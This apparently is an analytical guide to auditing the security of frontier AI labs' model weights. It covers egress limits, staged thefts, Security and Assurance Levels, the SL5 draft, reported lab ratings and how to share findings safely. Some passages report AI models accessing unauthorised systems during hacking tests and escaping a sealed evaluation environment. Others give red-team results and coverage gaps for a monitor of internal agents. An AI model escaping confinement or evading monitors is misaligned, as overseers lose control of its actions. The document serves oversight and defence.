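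For hardware, the auditors compare machines with purchase records and check that their built-in software matches the manufacturer's approved version. A testing laboratory can take a few machines apart to look for tampering, but it can't examine them all, and it may miss tampering that happened before the manufacturer recorded what a normal machine looks like. The auditors should choose which machines to inspect, because the AI lab could otherwise offer its newest and best-documented ones.

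Anthropic's physical defences may need extra attention. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) says the company built prototypes of isolated computing environments but did not focus on the corresponding physical controls because it prioritised other work. In October it added a goal for the physical security of data centres as it builds more of its own.

Supplier checks usually begin with a questionnaire and a contract. Anthropic's 2025 report requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including restricted access, audit logs, protection against insiders and penetration testing. A contract shows that the partner agreed to these controls, but auditors need the partner's logs or test results to know whether it complied. The check fails if the lab audits its large cloud provider thoroughly but overlooks a small company that holds a working key to the models.

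### Testing whether anyone notices

Tests of detection and response are among the most demanding, because they depend on people, software and authority working together, often outside working hours. In a simpler version, managers talk through an imagined theft. This can reveal, for example, that two departments each expected the other to call the FBI, but not whether an alarm would have gone off. To test the alarm, auditors need to stage a harmless event without warning the defenders, then measure how long they take to notice it and how long they take to stop it.

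Those two times can differ greatly. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was probably the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview that Bloomberg had reported. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out, but the route had been open for several weeks without anyone there noticing. An audit that recorded only the 90 minutes would make Anthropic's defences look much better than they were.

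The unauthorised access by Claude models during hacking tests took even longer to find. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office complained that the first incident known at the time had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. That criticism seems fair. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the fourth incident, which Anthropic found only in August, dated from January. The search that followed flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review.

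A monitor may see very little of what agents do. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reported that one monitor examined 25% of the exchanges in which its most common internal agents took actions, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. If a monitor picks 0.2% of exchanges at random, it has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the 100 exchanges in a harmful run, and it must then recognise the harm. Auditors should ask for the coverage of each kind of traffic, because an average would hide the gaps.

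A good result in a staged test doesn't show that the lab would catch a quieter attacker. The result is also misleading if defenders have guessed the date, or if the auditors stop the clock when an alarm sounds. Larkfield has responded only once someone with the authority to disconnect the weight store has done so.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Egress limits rely on the weights being large. A file of S bytes contains 8S bits, so at R bits per second it takes 8S/R seconds to leave the network. A 1-terabyte weight file, for example, contains 8 trillion bits.

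| Maximum speed out of the network | Time for 1 terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

The difference between 2.2 hours and 93 days is the difference between a theft that could finish overnight and one that a weekly check might catch. But the auditors have to verify several things before the 93 days mean anything:

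- **The size of the smallest useful copy.** Labs may keep compressed versions of a model because they are cheaper to run. A version a quarter of the size would leave in 23 days.
- **The total speed.** If 100 machines can each send 1 megabit per second, together they can send the file in 22 hours.
- **Every way out.** The limit must cover backups, maintenance connections, and links to other data centres and cloud partners. It does nothing about a drive that someone carries out of the building.
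- **Who can change the limit.** If an administrator can raise it alone, an attacker who takes over the administrator's account can do the same.
- **Exceptions.** When Larkfield sends a new model to partner B, it needs a fast connection. The auditors should find out who opens it, where it leads and whether it closes afterwards.
- **How soon someone would notice and act.** If the defenders need 100 days, a 93-day delay doesn't save the weights.

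The auditors can test much of this by sending harmless data from several places and measuring the transfer speed and the time until someone responds. Anthropic took almost as long as the 93 days in the example to discover the first hacking-test incidents. That delay came from a failure to review transcripts, so it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic would notice unusual network traffic, but it suggests that auditors shouldn't assume three months is long enough for a lab to notice.

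Customers create another problem because the answers they receive also have to leave the network. If Larkfield's customers receive a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, the traffic needs 32 megabits per second. A connection of that speed could carry out a 1-terabyte file in about 2.9 days, but a limit of 1 megabit per second would shut down the product. Larkfield therefore needs a separate channel for answers, with checks that nothing else passes through it, and the auditors need to test that channel separately.

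Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It is meant to reveal tampering with a model, but such a check may eventually also make it harder for someone to disguise other data as the model's answers.

In May 2025, Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" and said it hoped eventually to make them low enough that stealing model weights undetected would be very difficult. To set the limits, the company had already had to learn how data left its systems. In February 2026, it put them first in a list of ten notable controls and said they made copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* again lists ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them. Readers can't tell whether the egress limits are among the six.

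Later that month, Anthropic said it had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This is stronger than slowing traffic down, although traffic can still leave through approved exceptions. The company is also considering stricter separation. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

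None of these accounts includes a speed or the result of a test, so outsiders can't do the calculation for Anthropic. The company has some reason to keep the speed secret. But an auditor could measure how long the smallest useful copy would take to leave and confirm publicly that defenders would probably stop it sooner, without revealing either time.

### AI models as testers

AI models can now do some of the testing. Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes that confine its training and evaluation work. At Larkfield, a model could compare every access rule with the policy each night, whereas human testers would probably do this only a few times a year.

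Anthropic has also published a comparison of human testing with an automated system it built to find ways past its filters against biological weapons. The human results came from bug bounties, in which outsiders earn rewards for finding flaws. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system did better than the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

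This is impressive, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has not yet published a detailed account. Also, the filters stop customers from misusing a model but don't protect its weights. Software can probably detect fairly easily whether a filter let a forbidden answer through. It is much harder to assess whether an intruder could have bribed a guard or persuaded a colleague to approve a request, so these results don't mean software can replace a red team.

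A model that looks for weaknesses can itself cause harm, as the incidents of 2026 showed. Anthropic now asks partners that test its less restricted models to close off internet access, monitor the model live and take further precautions that would also suit a security audit. Partners should first have the model look for a way out of the test environment while they supervise it closely. They should tell the model what it must not do ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because the description may be false.

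The auditors also have to choose whose model to use. If they test Larkfield with Larkfield's own model, a defect in the model could affect both the defences and the test. Using a rival's model over the internet would send the rival a description of Larkfield's weaknesses. A sensible compromise is to run a model with published weights on Larkfield's machines, even if it is somewhat less capable, and have people check its most important conclusions.

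### Weaknesses that can't wait

AI also helps attackers, which shortens the time a lab can safely leave a known weakness unfixed. Security teams have always postponed some repairs, often because exploiting the weakness would take an expert several weeks. Such delays are harder to justify if a model can do much of the expert's work.

In May 2025 Thiergart described someone using OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, which people had considered a high bar for a model. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had, according to Anthropic, used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed environment during an evaluation, and agents in AISI's tests had acted against real targets without permission. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company's own evaluations of Mythos 5 found a meaningful leap in hacking ability. The company limited access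 to the model. According to the blog post, equally capable models are already freely available, but it gives no test results to support this.

Criminals may not yet be using the strongest models much. In a September report on misuse it had disrupted since December 2025, Anthropic (2026) described cases involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of distillation, involved its more capable Fable or Mythos-class models. This is mildly reassuring, but the report covers only notable cases that Anthropic detected, and attackers can use other companies' models.

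None of this evidence measures how long a lab has before someone exploits a particular weakness, so auditors can't use it to calculate a safe deadline. They can still reject "difficult to exploit" as a reason to delay a fix unless someone has recently tested that claim with a capable model. Auditors also shouldn't wait for the final report to raise a weakness on the path to the model weights.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its exposure was growing faster than its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict conditions before returning to their previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic has not published figures showing how much harder its systems became to break into.

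### The few results that labs have published

Very few results of security tests at frontier labs have been published. One of the few reports that describe the test's design and give numbers covers the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI agents. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get harmful actions past the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic says none was as severe as those it already knew about.

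The results below compare the first version of one monitor with a later version that reasons before deciding. They cover METR's attacks and some of Anthropic's own tests.

| Material the monitor examined | First version flagged | Later version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| METR's attacks needing medium effort, grouped by strategy | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| METR's best strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
| Attacks written by a model | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
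| Attacks staged by Anthropic's staff | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real actions that were reckless or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Internal traffic in general (lower is better) | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version did better against most human attacks, but METR's best strategy still defeated it almost every time. Anthropic acknowledges that these protections depend significantly on attackers not knowing the weaknesses. Some of the groups are also very small, and the later version's worse result on real actions is due to a single case. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that looks bad, and the 0% is more useful to readers than a general statement that outsiders tested the system.

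The other public results are less detailed. Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside systems. It found various configuration mistakes that models had used, but did not say how many. Its 2025 report mentions penetration tests, red team exercises and outside audits. Anthropic says the audits led to important suggestions for improving the design of its controls, but doesn't say what they were. Hacktron AI's account of reaching OpenAI's internal systems describes a real route into a lab, but a successful break-in by three researchers doesn't show how the rest of the defences would perform.

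No frontier lab appears to have published the result of an attempt to steal its weights or a stand-in for them, so outsiders have to rely partly on informal judgements. In May 2025, for example, Thiergart gave her own estimate that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few were beginning some SL4 work and others were much further behind. That estimate is now well over a year old.

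More openness is possible, as the Bank of England's summaries of CBEST tests show. They report common weaknesses without exposing those of any one bank. They don't include a success rate comparable with METR's results, but other banks can use them to decide what to check. A similar summary for frontier labs would need more care because there are only a handful of them, and readers could often guess which lab had the problem.

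## Grading the defences and stating how sure the auditors are

After the tests, Larkfield's board needs two grades based on the auditors' findings. One is a Security Level, which shows what attackers the defences can probably stop. The other shows how far anyone can rely on that conclusion, given what the auditors saw and how much they took on trust.

Readers often confuse the strength of a lab's defences with how sure the auditors are, because a thorough audit sounds like a good result. Suppose one lab claims SL4, and its auditors spend three weeks reading policies and find nothing to contradict the claim. A second lab lets a team examine whatever it likes for two years, and the team concludes that one capable hacker could steal the weights. The second lab's very low grade is well supported, but the first lab's high grade has almost no evidence behind it, so nobody knows whether its defences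 are any better.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how sure the auditors are of their conclusions. They accept that an audit at a high AAL could find a lab's safeguards very poor, but they expect many published results to look better because labs can fix weaknesses before publication.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can largely rule out | What it may still miss |
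|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Models through an interface; written statements; some documents and interviews | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures | Staff who ignore the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Internal records, past incidents, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Negligence and basic control failures in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
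| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or employee; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; logs that reveal tampering; hardware samples to take apart | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Evasion methods nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

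"Frontier AI Auditing", a paper from January 2026, recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It loosely estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. At AAL-3, someone other than the lab would have to pay. The paper suggests that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon after publication.

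Security auditors need to adapt these levels because the bottom of the scale mostly involves access to a model, and auditors learn nothing about the network by prompting a model for three weeks. A better measure for a security audit is how much of the evidence the auditors gathered themselves. If they read Larkfield's policies and accept its inventory, they are working at roughly AAL-1. If they spend several months checking logs, searching for stray copies and staging thefts, they come closer to AAL-2. They could still miss a copy that somebody had hidden on a system outside their sample.

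An audit can also have stronger evidence for some conclusions than for others. Larkfield's auditors may have tested the network for months but relied on a landlord's own report about the guards at a leased data centre. They should therefore give an assurance level for each important conclusion, since a single level for the whole audit would make the conclusion about the guards look better supported than it is.

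### From findings to a Security Level

A lab's grade can depend on whether auditors use RAND's classes of attacker or its lists of measures. A lab may have every measure listed for a level and still leave a copy of the weights where a thief can reach it, or it may lack one measure but have another that does the same job.

The auditors therefore need a rule for missing measures, which RAND does not supply. If they insist on every measure, a lab could lose its grade over a missing form. Averaging would be worse, because excellent passwords could then make up for an unlocked door that a thief could still use. A better rule is to grade a lab no higher than its least protected route to the weights allows. If an OC2 attacker could probably take the weights by even one route, the lab has not reached SL2, however good its other defences are.

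Here is how the rule might apply to Larkfield's claim of SL3 for its weights.

| Finding | Weakest attacker who could use it | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| A forgotten backup server, reachable from the internet, holds the weights behind a weak password | OC2: one capable hacker with a few weeks | SL1 at most, until Larkfield deletes the copy |
| One administrator can raise the egress limit alone, and no other defence would stop him from taking a copy | OC3: an insider | SL2 at most |
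| Approvers accept most requests for access within ten seconds | OC3, unless the interface would prevent copying anyway | The auditors must judge whether the interface is enough |
| Nobody has checked the servers at a leased site for tampering | Unknown | The auditors can't confirm SL3 at that site |
| Larkfield searches its data centres for hidden devices but doesn't record the dates | None found | No change, but Larkfield should start keeping records |

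A thief needs only one copy, so a single server is enough to justify the cap, though Larkfield might complain that it outweighs a year of work. Deleting the copy may take an afternoon, after which the auditors can check again and lift the cap.

Most of the table's middle column requires judgement. The auditors have to estimate which attackers would find a weakness and manage to exploit it, and RAND's experts often disagreed about such estimates. The auditors must also decide whether two defences are independent. RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3, and Larkfield could cite its approval system and its egress limit, but these count as one layer if the same administrator can switch off both. Two members of the audit team could grade the findings separately and then compare their grades, and the report should record any disagreement they can't resolve.

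### What a clean test result proves

When a lab's defences have stopped several staged thefts, auditors can calculate an upper limit on the success rate of such attempts. Suppose the n attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success. The chance that all of them fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the auditors can exclude any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%, so the highest success rate still compatible with no successful thefts is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

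| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible with the result | Time, if one team makes 12-week attempts back to back |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 26% | 2.3 years |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6.9 years |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 13.6 years |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 69 years |

After ten failures in a row, the testers might still succeed about one time in four. After thirty, their success rate could still be as high as 9.5%. A real attacker can try more than once, and at 9.5% per attempt, ten independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

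RAND defines an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart" OC3 operations but gives no percentage, and the number of attempts auditors need depends on that percentage. If "likely" means more than half the time, five attempts, all thwarted, are enough for 95% confidence. If it means at least 90% of the time, the auditors need 29. They should agree on a meaning before testing starts, because once the results are in, the lab will prefer whichever meaning it has met.

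Real attempts are also not independent, because the same testers tend to use the same methods, start from the same kind of account and overlook the same things. If ten attempts consist of two methods tried five times each, and repeating a method always gives the same result, the auditors have only two independent results, which are consistent with a success rate of up to 78%. Larkfield may also fix weaknesses between attempts, in which case the early attempts tested a network that has since changed.

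The testers' success rate is weak evidence of how well attackers with more people or better tools would do, however many times the testers try. An attacker with inside knowledge can also choose the best method, while testers often spread their effort over several. For example, METR's best strategy against Anthropic's monitor almost always worked.

Since no lab can afford hundreds of staged thefts, the auditors should look more closely at why each one failed. If the testers had full control of a server but a hardware device let out only 1 megabit per second, the same device would probably slow down real criminals too. If they failed because an engineer happened to look at a screen at 3 a.m., Larkfield was lucky. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, kept in the history of its safety policy, include fake model weights as bait for intruders. Such bait can catch only intruders who do not know which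 file is genuine.

### The draft SL5 standard

An auditor assessing a lab against SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, needs more detail than RAND's list provides. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to supply it. Their non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, published version 0.1 in March 2026. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate that protection within six months of deciding to.

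The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. It repeats controls from the catalogue, then fills in their blanks or adds guidance for AI labs. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain sensitive commands, which each organisation chooses. The draft adds that for operations on model weights, at least one of the two must hold the highest clearance in the lab's own vetting scheme.

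The controls fall into ten families:

- access control
- configuration management
- identification and authentication
- physical and environmental protection
- programme management
- personnel security
- acquisition of systems and services
- supply chain risk
- protection of systems and communications
- integrity of systems and information

Together they describe a lab very different from today's. The research network is not connected to any outside network. Inside it, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", each confined to one facility, where only tested and signed code may run. A physical device limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large for that limit must be moved on encrypted drives. The rooms have no wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. Only staff with the highest clearance may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at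 all times.

Thiergart and colleagues started with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Their draft, version 0.1, still lacks most of the ordinary controls that an SL5 lab would also need. Later versions will map the standard to Impact Level 6, which the US Defense Department uses for cloud systems that hold secret information. They will probably also add measures aimed at misaligned AI models, which the draft treats as a kind of insider but does not yet address separately. A lab could therefore meet everything in version 0.1 without reaching SL5, so no auditor should award the grade on that basis.

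Some of the problems may not have solutions yet. The group doesn't know whether private vetting can keep out a foreign spy, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data, or whether encryption can protect long-distance links from the most capable states. If encryption can't, labs may be unable to train one model across several distant sites. Current chips also fall short, and Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on the host computer's processor for some of its protection.

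Auditors should watch for two features of the draft. Where it leaves a value blank, the lab chooses it, so one lab could comply by checking its software lists every day and another by checking them every year. The draft also lets the lab's own chief security officer or site manager accredit its secure rooms. That may be practical, but the lab is then approving its own work, and outside auditors would have to inspect the rooms again.

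The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, which does not mean that they endorse it. Their knowledge should make the standard more workable, but their employers would benefit from an easier one. People who don't work for a lab should therefore have the final say on the difficult requirements.

### The reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

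On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. ProtoThema English's *No one is safe* (2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

The accounts in both outlets leave out who made the assessments, when, which systems they covered and how much the assessors were allowed to see. Readers therefore get a Security Level but no assurance level, and can't tell whether the rating rests on months of simulated attacks or a few interviews.

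The difference between being at SL3 and just below it is also bigger than "at or slightly below" suggests. A lab at SL3 can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders, whereas a lab just below it has formally reached only SL2 and can't claim to stop either. ProtoThema English takes the rating to mean that the companies can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by advanced states, which is too generous unless they are at SL3.

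In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, as saying the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen has studied their security practices, but it is unclear whether she had seen the assessments. She thinks better protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access, all of which could slow the companies' research. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs could do a lot more and should be required to.

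Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more, and that government and industry had to work on this together. OpenAI told the newspaper that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In the replies as reported, neither company disputed the rating or offered evidence about it.

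The rating is plausible, since Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were already moving from SL2 towards SL3. If she and the two unnamed people are all correct, OpenAI and Anthropic advanced by at most one level between her estimate and the assessments. But few people know how well the labs protect their weights, so the two estimates may share some sources.

### What the labs say about their own defences

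Anthropic has published more about its defences than the other leading labs. In its 186-page risk report of August 2026, it says its protections are designed to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. They are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that can combine new zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer meets that higher standard. It can't inspect its rivals, but its claim is consistent with Nevo's 2025 statement that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states.

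Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, after its own scale of AI Safety Levels, and readers could easily mistake this for RAND's SL3. The two differ mainly in how they treat insiders, whom RAND includes among the threats at SL3. According to the policy history in Anthropic (2026), ASL-3 at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, 2025, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It activated ASL-3 the same month. An auditor could therefore find that Anthropic fully meets ASL-3 but falls short of SL3. The company may have had good reasons for the change, but a lab that sets its own standard can pass by changing the standard as well as by improving its defences.

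In 2025 Anthropic said it was using more than 100 security controls. That count can't establish a Security Level, because a thief may need to defeat only a few of them. The August report more usefully explains why a lab's position can worsen even if its defences stay the same. New computing sites come from suppliers with uneven security, and attackers gain from better models faster than defenders do. As labs make it harder to copy a model through its answers, stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive.

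The August report also shows the limits of self-assessment, since a lab can't report a failure it hasn't noticed. In February, Anthropic rated one kind of biological risk as very low, without knowing that some of its filters had been off for months. It deserves credit for correcting the rating in August. The Next Web remarks that it is unusual for a safety report to correct the previous one.

Outside review would help. METR, which had access to some non-public material, concludes in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its argument that the risk from automated R&D was very low. That section was not about security, but the review shows that a knowledgeable outsider can reject a lab's reasoning. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, had the power to request an outside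 review of the August report. It had not done so when the report appeared, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable account of which attackers it can stop. *FT*, Babel's Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times story, describes some of OpenAI's security measures, citing sources at the company. OpenAI kept much of its technology on isolated systems, used fingerprint scanners at some doors and blocked unapproved internet connections. Staff working on the o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. The people who later told Reuters about OpenAI's single code repository described a much more open company. Both descriptions could be accurate for different teams, but neither is enough to grade OpenAI's defences.

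Google DeepMind has published the security levels it recommends, but these don't show what the company has achieved. In 2025 Nevo criticised an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He also complained that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism more likely. Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a report that grades their own defences either.

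### Criticisms of the scale

RAND designed its levels around the theft of model weights, so a lab could earn a high grade while a saboteur altered its next model undetected. Later work has tried to correct this. Nevo's proposal for SL5 covers tampering and sabotage, and the SL5 draft aims to protect the weights, research, inputs and outputs from theft, alteration and disruption. But "SL5" now has more than one meaning. Even within the draft, the requirements for a building depend on whether the lab is mainly worried about theft or also about sabotage. Readers of a certificate marked only "SL5" would not know which version the auditors had checked.

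Another criticism is that the upper levels are too vague to grade. RAND's own experts disagreed about them. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that some of the measures, especially at SL5, still need research and development. In the meantime, it directs developers to established NIST standards as general guidance for protecting weights. The SL5 draft partly addresses the criticism, because an auditor can check whether a room has an unbroken outer wall or whether an enclave runs unsigned code. It is much harder to check whether a vetting scheme would expose a patient spy. For now, auditors can grade up to SL3 with reasonable consistency, but at SL4 and above they should list the measures they confirmed and be cautious about assigning a level.

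The most serious objection is that no lab can keep out a determined major power, which would make the top grade either unreachable or misleading. Some of the experts RAND consulted believed this. Supporters of the scale can reply that RAND defines SL5 as protection against most operations by the top class of attacker, not all of them. Even the most capable states can mount only a few such operations a year, so they may choose another target if stealing a lab's weights would require one.

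This reply gives a convincing reason to build the defences, but it does not justify calling a lab "state-proof". Nor should labs use the difficulty of SL5 as an excuse to stop at SL3. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps such recommendations in a separate chapter from the company's own roadmap. The auditors should grade a lab on the defences it has. Anthropic can argue that a lab which slowed down alone to reach SL4 would fall behind less careful rivals, and that may be true, but it does not change what a thief could take.

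## Sharing the findings without helping an attacker

A thief would pay for the report in which auditors grade Larkfield's defences. The engineers can't repair much without it, and the board, the government, other labs and the public all have some claim to know what it contains. But these readers need different details. An engineer has to know which permission on which server is wrong, but a member of the public doesn't. Writing a separate version for each audience is safer than writing one long report and blacking out parts of it.

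### What each audience needs

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other staff and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary, with the auditor confirming that it is fair. This is a good default for the report, but it shares too much detail about individual findings. A director deciding whether to delay a launch doesn't need the commands that give access to the stored model weights, and directors' email accounts are attractive targets for attackers. The scheme below is based on what each reader has to do.

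| Audience | What it has to do | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Close the route | The exact flaw, how to reproduce it and the test that will confirm the repair | Findings about systems they don't run |
| Board | Pay for repairs, delay a launch or hold someone to account | Severity, effect on the grade, a deadline and the name of the person responsible | Server names and attack steps |
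| Government | Warn, investigate or help | Who might use the flaw, what a theft would mean for the country and whether one may have happened | Most technical details, unless an agency is helping with the repair |
| Other labs | Look for the same weakness at home | The pattern | The name of the lab |
| Public | Decide how far to trust the lab | Scope, grade, assurance level and whether the lab has made repairs | Anything that helps someone find a way in |

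Suppose that in March 2027 the auditors log in with a contractor's account and find that it can read a backup of Larkfield's newest weights. No alarm goes off, and the backup server has kept no logs since Larkfield moved its storage in January. The account needs a physical key, so a distant hacker would struggle to use it, but the contractor could have copied the file. The auditors might write these five messages:

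| Audience | Message |
|---|---|
| Engineers | Account ctr-0417 can read the weights on server bk-12, because the group "data-prep" kept its old permissions after the January move, and bk-12 sends no logs to the monitoring system. Remove the group's access, replace the server's keys and connect the logs, and we will repeat the test. |
| Board | A dishonest contractor could have copied Larkfield's newest model unnoticed, which limits Larkfield to SL2 until it closes the route. The head of infrastructure has until Friday to do so, and we will test the repair next week. |
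| Government | For about ten weeks a contractor could have taken Larkfield's newest model, which is good at hacking, and missing logs mean that Larkfield can't rule out a theft. Does the FBI know of any foreign interest in the contractor's employer? |
| Other labs | After moving storage, check whether any group that includes contractors has kept access to weights. Check also that backup servers send their logs to the monitoring system. |
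| Public | On June 30, 2027, Larkfield met SL3 at its three data centres and partner A, but we did not examine partner B, which also holds its newest weights. We found one serious weakness in access to the weights, which Larkfield has repaired, but its records can't show whether anyone used it first. |

Larkfield would most like to delete the last clause of the public message. It could write "we found no evidence of theft" instead, which would be true but misleading, because the server kept no logs that could have shown a theft. The clause should stay, since it doesn't help a thief.

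The engineers should get their message the same day, and the board and the FBI soon afterwards. Other labs can be warned once Larkfield has closed the route on its own systems, because a warning this specific might let someone guess where it came from. The public statement should wait until the auditors have repeated the test.

### How long a detail stays dangerous

Some details stop being useful to a thief within hours of a repair, while others stay useful for years. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

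| Detail | What a thief could do with it | When the danger fades |
|---|---|---|
| An account name, key or server address | Try to get in today | Within hours, once the lab has closed the route and someone has tested the repair |
| A configuration mistake | Use it, or look for the same mistake elsewhere in the lab | When the lab has corrected every affected system, which may take weeks |
| A flaw in widely used software | Attack the lab and anyone else who runs the software | Months or years, because some users update late |
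| What the monitoring misses | Act without setting off an alarm | When the lab closes that particular gap |
| The network's layout and the location of each copy | Plan a route to the weights | Years, because labs can't easily rebuild a whole network |
| The names of people with access | Choose whom to bribe or threaten | When they lose access, or later if they remember secrets |
| The grade | Pick the least protected lab | When the lab improves |

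Releasing a repair for widely used software can make things worse at first, because attackers compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack users who haven't updated. AI probably speeds this up. In *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*, Riley quotes a letter in which 35 American trade associations warn that AI is "collapsing the window" between the discovery of a weakness and its use. The associations were lobbying for a law at the time, but their warning fits what AI models did to outside systems in 2026.

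Details that look harmless separately can also help an attacker when combined. The people who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview reportedly guessed its location with help from information stolen from another company. A lab should therefore be slower to release facts about its layout and staff, which it can't easily change, than facts about a mistake it has corrected.

### Limiting who reads the report

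Accountants deal with this problem by writing two documents. A SOC 2 report describes the system, lists the auditor's tests and records where controls failed. Its use is restricted to the company, its customers and others who know enough to interpret it. A SOC 3 report gives the auditor's opinion and a short description of the system but leaves out the tests and their results, so the company can put it on its website.

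A SOC 2 report, which describes the auditor's tests and their results, is meant for a restricted audience. But a company with thousands of business customers may hand it out thousands of times, and a spy can become a customer. A SOC 3 report is safe to publish but contains very little detail. An auditor can give a favourable opinion despite several failed tests if the failures weren't serious enough to change that opinion, and someone who reads only the SOC 3 report won't learn about them. A public summary of a lab audit should therefore also include the number of serious findings and how many the lab has fixed.

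Security teams mark single messages using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share them. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the current version, which has four labels and a stricter form of one of them (FIRST, 2022). The American agency CISA adopted this version in November 2022 (CISA, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*), so a lab and the government can use the same labels.

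| Label | Who may see it | What Larkfield might put under it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people in that meeting or exchange | The exact flaw, before the repair |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The message to the board |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it | A warning to partner A about a fault in its storage service |
| GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | The pattern for other labs |
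| CLEAR | Anyone | The public summary |

The labels are quick to understand, but they don't stop anyone from forwarding a message. sematicon's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 (TLP 2.0)* says that the protocol is not a classification scheme and was not designed to set rules for handling or encryption. Leaks between levels are a familiar problem. In a presentation on the new version, CERT.br (2022), a Brazilian incident-response team, listed future work that included how to keep AMBER information from being treated as GREEN in practice. Labels work best in small groups whose members expect to need each other's help again. Larkfield should give the engineers' message to named people on its own machines, whatever colour it puts at the top.

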